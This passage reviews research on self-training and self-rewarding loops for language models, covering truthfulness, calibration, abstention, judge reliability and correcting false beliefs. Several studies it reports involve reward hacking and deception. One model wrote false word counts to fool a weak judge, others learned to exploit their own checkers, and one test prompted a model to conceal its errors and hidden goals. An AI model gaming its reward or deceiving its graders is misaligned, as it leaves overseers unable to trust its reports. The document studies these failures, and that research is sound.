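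The main version of Zhang and colleagues' method uses known answers, although they describe the method as relying only on the model's internal knowledge. Before the DPO round, they tuned the judge on about 82,000 prompts, using a separate program to check the model's sampled answers against the correct ones. They also tested two versions that are much closer to pure self-rewards. One used an untuned judge, and the other preferred the largest group of samples with the same meaning.

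TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as true but uninformative. The middle column shows the share of true but uninformative replies, which is the share that are true minus the share that are both true and informative.

| Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA (% of replies) | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
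| Before training | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Agreement among samples | 42 | 2 | 56 |
| Untuned self-evaluation | 41 | 3 | 55 |
| Self-evaluation tuned on known answers | 53 | 2 | 45 |

With either self-reward, Llama 2 stopped declining to answer, and most of the added replies were false. The share of informative replies that were true went from 44% to 43%. Only the judge tuned on known answers made the model more accurate when it answered. Zhang and colleagues say that version balances accurate information against acknowledging its limits, but it too almost never declined to answer.

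Other results with the untuned judge were better. Llama 2's multiple-choice accuracy on the same test rose from 28.9% to 43.2%, close to the 44.1% it reached with the tuned judge. The older Llama 7B also gave true answers more often, although its baseline figures come from earlier papers. But the untuned judge was weak on misconceptions. Given a correct and an incorrect answer, it scored the correct one higher 51% of the time on TruthfulQA, where chance is 50%, and 80% of the time on a test of common sense.

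Tuned self-evaluation raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 40.5% to 46.5%. But the biographies also contained more claims overall, so the average number of false claims per biography rose from 12.7 to 14.4.

The method in *GRATH* (2024) does repeat the training. In each round, the updated model generates new "correct" answers to replace the old ones in the training pairs, while the "incorrect" answers stay fixed. The new answers should improve as the model becomes more truthful. But a model that applies the school rounding rule would generate 55 as the correct answer, and if the fixed incorrect answer happened to be 54, every round would train the model towards the error.

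### What factuality labels change

Ordinary preference data can also make a model less factual. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) ran one stage of DPO on seven open models with a fixed reference policy. The preferences came from Skywork, a collection of comparisons by people and other models, so the models were not training on their own preferences. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

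| Hallucination rate | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. Chaduvula and colleagues' method, F-DPO, adds a label to each answer that marks it as factual or not. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It also changes the loss on pairs with a factual winner and a false loser to

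$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(y_w)-d_\theta(y_l)-\lambda\,]\big)$$

with $\lambda=100$. In standard DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient starts at one half and shrinks as training separates the two answers. Here the weight stays above one half until the log-odds in favour of the factual answer have risen by 100, so training keeps working on these pairs. For Qwen2-7B, swapping alone lowered the rate from 0.238 to 0.176, slightly below where the model started, and the stronger loss brought it down to 0.082. Gemma 2 2B ended above its starting rate even with F-DPO.

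GPT-4o-mini produced the labels and also graded the results, so some of the improvement could reflect its mistakes, although its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (0.8). The pattern held for the one model tested on TruthfulQA, which has its own answer key. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with a single correct option fell from 50.0% to 47.2% with standard DPO and rose to 58.5% with F-DPO.

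Chaduvula and colleagues also added invented false answers and balanced the data across combinations of labels. False answers may therefore be marked as preferred more often in their data than in ordinary preference data, which would exaggerate the harm from standard DPO. When a model trains on its own preferences, how often false answers are preferred would depend on the model's judgment.

### Confidence

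Preference training might damage calibration because maximising expected reward favours putting all the probability on the likeliest answer. Suppose an answer is right in 60% of cases and the model gives it probability $q$. Supervised training maximises the average log-probability of the correct answer, $0.6\log q+0.4\log(1-q)$, which peaks at $q=0.6$. Training on reward maximises $0.6q+0.4(1-q)$, which keeps rising until $q=1$. *Know When You’re Wrong* (2026) makes a similar argument and reports that supervised training cut the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

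In a loop, though, supervised training calibrates the model to whatever answers the loop selected. If a majority vote has labelled every rounding question with the school rule's answer, the model fits those labels best by being completely confident in 55.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) write in *EpiCaR* that repeated self-training that reinforces only successful reasoning improves accuracy but makes models overconfident and less able to represent uncertainty. This is plausible even when the selected answers are correct, because the model never trains on an example of its own failure.

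Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked when a developer should recalibrate a model that improves itself repeatedly. Their rounds consist of prompting. The model answers a question, criticises the answer and revises it, with no change to its parameters between rounds. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had trained on worked reasoning, and tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

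$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\big|$$

where $B_k$ is the set of answers in bin $k$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are a bin's accuracy and average confidence.

The calibration error generally rose over the rounds, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were less accurate than in the first. Huang and colleagues plot most of the errors without giving values. The only figure they give is an upper bound of 0.7 for Llama 2, and the DeepSeek model's error was higher than Llama 2's. An error of 0.7 would be very large, because a model that is overconfident in every bin can reach it only if its accuracy is 30% or less, and guessing on this test gives 25%.

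*Beyond Accuracy* recalibrates models with temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores for the possible answers by a number $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities. Its abstract recommends doing this in every round, but its results section and conclusion favour doing it once, after the last round. In the detailed results, calibrating first or in every round left the error relatively high, and for Llama 2 the error was well above its level without any calibration.

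The earlier two-answer calculation suggests why early calibration might not last in a training loop either. If the log-odds double every round, dividing them by four at the start delays the loop by exactly two rounds. Dividing them by two after every round would cancel the doubling, but the developer would need questions with known answers to keep choosing the right $\tau$. Temperature scaling also never changes which answer is most probable, so if there are two possible answers and 55 is the favourite, no value of $\tau$ can bring the confidence in 55 below 50%, even though 55 is always wrong.

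Results from prompting may not carry over to training. *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024) reports that across ten rounds of prompting on TruthfulQA, answers changed from right to wrong much more often than from wrong to right. *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry*, by contrast, reports that in a four-round prompting loop, carrying forward the model's most confident examples rather than its correct ones made no difference to the mathematics. The abstract adds that the choice does matter in reinforcement learning, because rewarding confidence inflates it.

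### When a loop stops saying "I don't know"

Whether a model admits ignorance depends heavily on how developers grade it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, because even a poor guess might be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

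Their remedy is to tell the model how errors will be scored, an idea that *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) develops further. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores $t$ and an error scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's probability of being right is above $t$. The threshold is the same if a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 3 points at $t=0.75$.

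They also tested a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

The argument concerns how developers choose between models, and it applies even more directly to a training loop, where the grade is the reward. Take a set of obscure questions on which a model is right 39% of the time when it answers, and suppose training can change how often it answers but not how accurate it is. With exact updates and the reference replaced each round, the log-odds of abstaining change each round by

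$$\frac{t-0.39}{\beta}$$

So the abstention rate goes to zero if $t$ is below 0.39 and to one if $t$ is above it. The first two rows of the table show this for $\beta=0.5$ and a model that initially abstains half the time.

| Probability of "I don't know" | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers, no credit for abstaining | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
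| Known answers, credit of 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Agreement among the model's answers, credit of 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The third row replaces the answer key with a self-reward on the rounding question. An answer's score is now its share of the samples that give an answer, which starts at 0.61 for 55 and 0.39 for 54. At first neither score reaches the fixed 0.75 credit for abstaining, so the model abstains more. But training also concentrates the answers on 55, which is wrong. By the third round 55 makes up 96% of the answers, so answering scores higher than abstaining and the model starts to answer again. By the tenth round it abstains only 6% of the time and otherwise almost always answers 55.

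When a plain majority vote counts "I don't know" as an answer, the self-training loop reinforces the most common response, regardless of accuracy. If the model abstains in 40% of samples, answers 55 in 37% and answers 54 in 23%, abstention wins the vote and the loop drives the abstention rate to 100%. If the model abstains in only 30%, 55 wins with 43% and the loop drives the abstention rate to zero.

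Training with known answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the rest. If training can only shift its general willingness to answer, its average accuracy of 55% is below the threshold $t=0.75$, and it learns to abstain even where it is nearly always right. *TruthRL* (2025) therefore includes a DPO method whose preference pairs rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer only on questions outside the model's knowledge, and a variant that builds such pairs repeatedly during training.

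### Training a model to admit mistakes

A developer can also train a model to report its errors after it has answered. In self-report fine-tuning, the model answers a factual question, the user asks whether it lied, and the developer trains it on a truthful reply. Half the training dialogues contain a wrong answer for the model to admit. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared using the model's own mistakes for those wrong answers with using wrong options it never chose, in one round of supervised training on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model.

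Training on supplied errors taught the model a more general willingness to admit mistakes than training on its own mistakes did. In one test, a prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any error, and a questioner then asked whether the answer was truthful. After training on supplied errors, the model's admission rate was 48 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. After training on its own mistakes, the gap was 5 points, about the same as without training. Training on supplied errors also worked much better at getting the model to disclose a hidden goal, such as extracting a user's email address.

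However, the model trained on supplied errors gave wrong answers to 48% of factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes. The original model's rate is 9% in the results section but "essentially 0%" in the summary. The model trained on supplied errors probably learned to give wrong answers about half the time, as in its training dialogues.

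Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether training on the model's own mistakes was less effective because the model believed them. They trained one version on wrong answers that the model gave 13% of the time on average and another on wrong answers that it gave 65% of the time. The two versions disclosed hidden goals about equally well, which counts against that explanation, though the test was small and most results come from a single training run. A self-preference loop can use only the model's own mistakes, and it would still need some outside check to identify them.

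OpenAI's confession training rewards a model's confession separately from its answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that after finishing a task, the model writes a second text listing what the task required and whether it complied. A judge model rewards this confession only for honesty, and the model keeps its reward for the task even if it admits to cheating. Confessing therefore earns more reward on average whenever the judge is more likely to accept an honest confession than a false denial. Barak and colleagues expect this to be common, because a model that has cheated can point to how it did so.

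Researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to deceive the judge by writing a false word count after each sentence, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the task. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the model's confessions about those failures rose to nearly 100%, even though the same judge scored them. This is a rare case in which researchers tracked a form of honesty throughout a long training run.

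The judge doesn't need known answers, so developers can add confessions to almost any training task. But a model can only confess what it knows. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess when they had failed through genuine confusion rather than deliberately. A model that wrongly believes `round(54.5)` returns 55 would not confess the error, which is honest by the definition used here, and a judge with the same belief would reward it.

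### From one round to many

A single round can show which way a judge's preferences push a model, but the result of many rounds depends on the reference policy and on whether the judge changes. Suppose Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate rose from 0.182 to 0.238 because the judge had a constant preference for some false answers. If the reference were replaced each round and each further round shifted the log-odds by the same amount, the rate would rise to 0.30, 0.38 and 0.46 over the next three rounds. If the original reference were kept, an exact update would leave the rate at 0.24.

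If the model is its own judge, the trend may even reverse from one round to the next. In the third row of the abstention table, the model answers "I don't know" more often for two rounds, then less often. Wang and colleagues' plain self-rewarding run on Llama 3 likewise improved for one round before its accuracy fell.

Single-round results are therefore most informative about loops with a fixed judge, such as a separate factuality model. For a self-preference loop, they mainly help identify errors the first judge already makes. Zhang and colleagues' untuned judge could barely distinguish truth from misconception on TruthfulQA, and a second round would have started with a model that declined to answer far less often.

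## What can correct a false belief inside a loop

An external signal can correct a false belief if it outweighs the model's own preference and the right answer appears in training. The two-answer calculation shows how strong the signal has to be. An experiment by Chauhan and colleagues shows how a loop can block a correction even when the answer key is right.

### A bonus for the true answer

When the reward is the model's own log-probability and the developer replaces the reference policy each round, exact training multiplies the log-odds on the false answer, $L$, by $1+1/\beta$. Suppose the developer also adds a bonus $e$ to the reward for the true answer. The reward gap in favour of the false answer is then $L_t-e$, so

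$$L_{t+1}=\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)L_t-\frac{e}{\beta}$$

A round changes nothing if $L=e$. Subtracting $e$ from both sides shows that this fixed point is unstable:

$$L_{t+1}-e=\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)(L_t-e)$$

Any distance from $e$ grows each round, so the loop corrects the belief only if its log-odds start below $e$. If they start above $e$, the loop strengthens the belief despite the bonus. $\beta$ affects how fast the belief changes but not the threshold.

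For example, when $e=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, a model that gives 55 a probability of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.405, just below the threshold. That probability falls to 0.58, 0.53, 0.44, 0.27 and 0.07 over five rounds. If the model instead starts with log-odds of 0.8, a probability of 0.69, the probability rises to 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.995 over four rounds despite the same bonus. A real model uses the same parameters to answer different questions, so the threshold in a real loop would be less sharp.

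The bonus also has to come early. If the first model trains for one round without it, its log-odds double to 0.81, and a bonus of 0.5 is no longer enough.

A fixed reference policy limits both how confident the model can become and how far it can be corrected. With the original model as the reference and $\beta=2$, the log-odds settle at $2L_0-e$. The first model then stops at a probability of 0.58 and still favours 55. It would switch only if the bonus were more than 0.81.

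The threshold exists because the self-reward pulls towards the false answer. If the developer drops the self-reward and keeps only the bonus, the log-odds fall by $e/\beta$ each round from any starting point.

An imperfect judge can supply the bonus. If a judge accepts true answers 90% of the time and false ones 40% of the time, and each acceptance earns one point, a true answer earns 0.5 points more on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with such a judge as the only reward. Let $J$ be the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If $J$ is positive, the loop converges to always answering correctly from any start where the model sometimes does so, and if $J$ is negative, it converges to always answering wrongly. Random errors by the judge slow the loop down but don't change where it ends. When Rad and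 colleagues deliberately corrupted test results while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

But $J$ can differ from question to question. A judge may be right on 95% of questions and still believe the school rounding rule. On `round(54.5)` it would accept every 55 and reject every 54, so $J$ would be −1.

### Three gates

Chauhan and colleagues tested whether a real training loop could correct beliefs they knew to be false, and they varied the source of the answer key. In each round, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote short Python tasks in response to 3,000 requests, then tried eight times to predict what each program would print. The researchers kept the tasks where one to seven of the eight answers matched the key. They trained the model on up to two matching solutions per task and started the next round with the updated model.

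The model already held two of the false beliefs before fine-tuning. One was the school rounding rule. The other was that integer division and remainders truncate towards zero. Python rounds down, so `-7 // 2` returns −4 instead of −3. The researchers planted two more by fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model read "at most *n*" as "less than *n*", and it counted "the *k*-th smallest" from zero, so it gave the third-smallest number when a task asked for the second.

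For the loop to correct a belief directly, some task has to pass three gates:

- Generation: the model must write a task on which the belief gives a wrong answer.
- Key: the answer key must contradict the belief, and it must be right if the correction is to lead to the truth.
- Passage: the model must sometimes give the key's answer, because the loop trains only on solutions that match the key.

A task that prints `round(55.5)` fails at the generation gate, because both rounding rules give 56.

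### Whose program supplies the key

Each task for the planted beliefs paired a sentence describing a function, such as counting the prices that are at most 16, with a program that implemented it. The model saw only the sentence and the input when answering. In one version of the loop, the answer key came from running the model's own program, which contained the misreading of "at most" in all 1,302 tasks the researchers checked. After three rounds, the model gave the true answer in no more than 3% of samples in each of four runs.

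In another version, the model from before the false belief was planted wrote a second program from the same sentence, and that program's output served as the answer key. The share of true answers started at 0.03 to 0.05. After three rounds it reached 0.58 and 0.28 in the two runs with strong planting, and 0.23 and 0.29 in the two with weak planting. One of the strong runs continued for six rounds and reached 0.88. In a control that never trained on such tasks, the share stayed at or below 0.04.

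The researchers say their setup nearly guaranteed that the model's own key would fail, because the planted misreading had already reached the programs. They also call the independent key an upper bound on what independence can achieve, because they knew that the model writing it didn't hold the false belief. A developer who doesn't know which beliefs are false can't choose a model on that basis. Even the model that wrote the independent key counted from zero in 5% to 34% of its programs for the "*k*-th smallest" tasks.

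The natural beliefs are simpler because they concern what a program prints, which can be checked by running it. After training with the program's output as the answer key, the share of rounding questions answered with the school rule fell from 0.61 to 0.04 in both runs. The division error fell from about 0.41 to 0.10 in one run and 0.06 in the other. A control trained on no tasks involving either belief also made fewer rounding errors, ending at 0.37 and 0.56, so some of the improvement may have come from training in general.

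The researchers also tried using the model's own prediction of the output as the key, without running anything. The rounding error ended at 0.67 in one run and 0.42 in the other. In the first round, these predictions were right on 22 of the 60 rounding tasks and followed the school rule on 14, so even this key contained some information about the truth.

### Beliefs held on nearly every sample

Even a correct answer key has little effect if the model almost never gives the correct answer. The table shows, for each belief, how many tasks passed in the first round of one run. For the natural beliefs, the key came from running the program, and for the planted ones, it came from the independent program.

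| False belief | Share of answers before | Tasks about it in round 1 | Tasks that passed | Share after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves round away from zero | 0.61 | 60 | 33 | 0.04 |
| Division truncates | 0.41 | 128 | 92 | 0.10 |
| "At most" excludes the limit, weak planting | 0.75 | 461 | 24 | 0.61 |
| "At most" excludes the limit, strong planting | 0.92 | 461 | 9 | 0.26 |
| Counting starts at zero, strong planting | 1.00 | 428 | 1 | 0.96 (six rounds) |

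The independent key was right on 395 of the 428 counting tasks, but only one task passed, and six rounds barely changed the belief. For "at most", the few tasks that passed weakened the belief enough for more to pass. In the strong run, the number that passed rose from 9 to 38, 76 and then 114 over four rounds.

These counts don't predict how fast a belief will change. The strongly planted "at most" belief had fewer passing tasks than the weakly planted one in the first round, yet it fell further. In another run from the same strongly planted model, the counting belief began to change after the loop trained on only eight counting tasks, and by the end its share had fallen to 0.61. Chauhan and colleagues don't know why. They treat the gates as necessary for a direct correction and note that beliefs can also shift through training on other tasks.

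### Corrections that go too far

A model can stop making an error by learning a different wrong rule. As the "at most" belief weakened, the model began to count numbers just above the limit. One solution included 17 among the prices that were at most 16. In the run that reached 0.88 on the original error, the share of answers that were too high rose from 0.07 to 0.46 on lists that didn't contain the limit, where the old misreading had given the right count. When the model gave its single most likely answer, the number of these lists it counted correctly fell from 37 to 23 out of 50. A test limited to questions the model got wrong under the old belief would have shown almost complete success.

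The training tasks may explain this. Across all runs with the independent key, only 4 of 10,924 "at most" tasks had a list that did not include the limit. On every other task, the correction was to also count the number equal to the limit. That fits the true rule, but it also fits a rule of counting up to the nearest number at or above the limit. The training solutions may also have contributed, because the loop checked only their final answers. Of the 840 solutions that the researchers could analyse, 29% began by stating the false reading, and 11% listed a number above the limit but still reached the right count.

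The natural beliefs showed weaker versions of the same problem. In one of two runs, the model began to round halves towards zero. This correctly gives 54 for 54.5, but it gives 55 for 55.5, which Python rounds to 56. The model made this error on 22% of such samples, up from 6%. After the correction for division, the model often added the divisor where it shouldn't, answering 9 instead of 0 for `-90 % 9`. The model also learned some of this rule in a control run, so the corrective tasks can't be its only source.

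The researchers then asked the planted model to write tasks in which the limit was missing from the list. It wrote none in 2,061 attempts, while the unplanted model wrote one in 27% of its attempts. Both models often changed the description instead, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". That change makes the false answer correct, so even an independent key matches it. Making the key independent of the model's beliefs therefore doesn't ensure that the question is independent of them.

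The researchers did not causally test where the wrong rules came from. They also couldn't test whether the missing tasks would help, because the model never wrote them. They used one small model with two runs per condition, and the size of the effect varied widely between runs. All the planting examples for "at most" had the limit in the list, which partly explains why the generated tasks did too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that each gate can block a correction than it is of how often this happens in larger loops.

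### Rewording the question or slowing the teacher

Several label-free methods try to make the key less dependent on the model's current answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested three versions in *Co-rewarding*. In the first, a larger model rewords every question, and the majority answer to each wording serves as the key for the other. In the second, the key is the majority answer of a teacher whose parameters are a slowly changing average of the model's own. The third combines the two.

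These methods mainly prevent collapse. Training with reworded questions alone was stable on 7,500 problems from MATH but still collapsed on about 14,000 from DAPO. Training with the slow teacher was stable on both. After training on DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 78.6% on MATH-500 with plain majority voting, 80.6% with the slow teacher, 81.6% with the combined method and 86.6% with known answers. Llama 3.2 3B scored 49.8% with the slow teacher and 49.4% with known answers.

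Rewording a question changes the answer key only if it changes the model's majority answer. Suppose a model favours 55 under one wording and 54 under the other, each with a probability of 0.60, and the two wordings have separate parameters. With $\beta=1$ and the reference replaced each round, the keys make both answers switch back and forth indefinitely. The disagreement stops the loop from settling on 55 but doesn't show that 54 is right. If the model favours 55 under both wordings, as it probably would if 55 came from a rule taught at school, both keys are 55.

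The slow teacher starts as a copy of the model, so it has the same false beliefs. Like labels taken once from the original model, it guards against collapse but doesn't correct a wrong majority answer.

### Checking instead of answering

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Solving a puzzle requires a search, but checking a solution takes only arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's own verdict on its solutions as the reward. Both models became much more accurate than when rewarded for confidence. Around step 200 the verdicts became less reliable, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own checker. The verdicts then recovered and stayed more than 50% accurate, while the share of correct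 solutions kept rising.

The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two checking prompts. An instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the model in training gives the verdict, so it is a self-reward in the sense used here. It works because the model is more reliable at arithmetic than at search. For most simple facts, checking an answer is no more reliable than producing one. On the rounding question, for example, checking whether `round(54.5)` returns 55 requires the same rule as answering.

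A judge can also be wrong about problems it is able to solve. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model judged the answers, and DPO trained it to favour the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, but accuracy was still 20%. In a control that rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's error rate stayed the same and accuracy rose by about three points, so training on the judge's verdicts had caused the rise in acceptance.

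Telling the judge to recompute the answer didn't help much, because it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one reduced this to 1.2%. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here.

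When Zhou used this stricter check as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed flat. The check stopped the model from learning to fool the judge but did not teach it more mathematics. It requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare exactly. On programming tasks, a 1.7B judge did slightly worse when it had to commit to its own solution first, because its solutions were mostly wrong. A judge that believes the school rounding rule would commit to 55 as its own solution and therefore accept 55 from the model.

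### Judges with shared errors

A separate judge makes correction possible wherever its beliefs differ from the model's. But a model that trains on the judge's verdicts long enough takes on the judge's errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) proves this for linear regression. In its setup, a model generates data, a verifier rejects points too far from its own estimate, and the model retrains on the rest. Over many rounds, the model converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the end point.

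Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 0.2, and the model starts at −1. As the model moves towards 0.2, its error shrinks to zero and then grows to 0.2. A developer who stopped measuring after the early rounds would expect the improvement to continue.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by having judges choose the better of two answers and comparing their choices with reference labels. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

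$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Five open models with two prompts each made ten judges, whose average correlation was 0.21. At that correlation, averaging their votes reduces random error about as much as averaging the votes of 3.5 independent judges. This estimate doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be.

Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 1.8 independent ones.

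Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference by developer among newer models, with an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and another kind of judge. Its results don't establish whether the cause is shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels.

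Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's vote was not always more accurate, though. On one data set, it was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another, it was right on 71.3%, compared with 68.0%.

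Training makes the judges' shared errors more harmful because it rewards the wrong answers that all the judges accept. Zhou rewarded an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. A larger Qwen judge not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

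### Getting the right answer into the samples

The passage gate needs a different remedy. If the right answer is rare but possible, drawing more samples helps. An answer with a 1% probability appears at least once in 47% of groups of 64 samples and in 92% of groups of 256. For beliefs held near 100%, Chauhan and colleagues suggest more samples, hints or a teacher's demonstration, but they didn't test any of these. STaR already uses such hints.

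As majority-vote training continues, false beliefs tend to become harder to correct. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through such training. With Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, 41% of samples were correct while the majority answer was still changing often, compared with 3% once it had settled.

Their method gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes, as long as the majority keeps changing. This alone raised Llama's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 24.1% to 27.6%. A second safeguard reduces the reward while the majority is unstable, and a third skips some updates on problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. With all three, average accuracy reached 29.2%, and the share of problems on which the model got worse fell from 60%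 to 28%.

This remedy keeps the right answer available but doesn't identify it. False minority answers earn the same reward as true ones, and the majority answer is still treated as correct. An answer given in 1% of samples would almost never reach a quarter of the votes, so the method wouldn't have helped with the counting belief.

### Facts that no program can check

Running a program or checking a formal proof is the most dependable way to check a model's answers. He et al. point out that a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable as the model improves. Tests of code can be incomplete, but moderate rates of random error in the checks may do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak average test score of 0.869 when 30% of correct solutions failed the check and 30% of wrong ones passed, compared with 0.892 when both rates were 5%. Each figure comes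 from very few runs.

These checks cover only questions that someone can turn into a program or a formal statement. No program can work out the temperature at which most cakes bake, for example. The table compares the remedies on claims that these checks can't cover.

| Remedy | Gate it opens | Does it reach facts that no program can check? |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs, checking proofs | Key | No |
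| Reworded questions | Key, if the wording changes the majority answer | Only where the model's belief is unsettled |
| Slow teacher | None for a belief the model already favours | No |
| Self-verification | Key, if checking is easier than answering | Rarely |
| Judge that answers first | Key, if the judge knows the answer | Yes, for short answers |
| Separate judge | Key, if its errors differ from the model's | Yes, except for shared errors |
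| More samples, hints, rewards for minority answers | Passage | Yes, but something else must supply the key |
| Questions and keys from documents | Generation and key | Yes, if the documents are right |

Documents are the most direct source of facts that can correct a false belief. In *SPICE* (2025), a model draws its questions and answer keys from a large collection of texts. Without the texts, the model improved only a little and could no longer produce suitably challenging questions.

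Fresh text helps at the generation gate because a model that writes its own questions tends to repeat them. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' runs, the number of tasks that involved the rounding belief fell from 60 to 20 within two rounds, and the number that involved division fell from 128 to 24. *SPADE* (2026) describes the same narrowing and gives the task writer newly sampled human text in every round. Its tasks are executable programs, though, so its answer keys don't cover facts about the world.

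Taking questions from documents isn't enough to correct a false belief if the answer key still comes from the model. In SCOPE, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), one model writes questions from documents, and a frozen copy of the original model sets the marking criteria and grades the answers. The documents widen the range of questions, but the original model's false beliefs can still decide the grades. The paper also covers Search Self-play, which bases its training targets on retrieved documents, so the answer key has a source outside the model.

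The document-based keys in *SPICE* can be wrong, although the paper presents them as ensuring factual accuracy. The model has to turn a passage into a question and an answer, and it could misread the passage, just as Chauhan and colleagues' model misread "at most". The passage may also be wrong. If a collection of web pages repeats a misconception more often than it states the fact, a key drawn at random from those pages will usually contain the misconception. For such questions, a good reference work would be a better source than a larger sample of the web.
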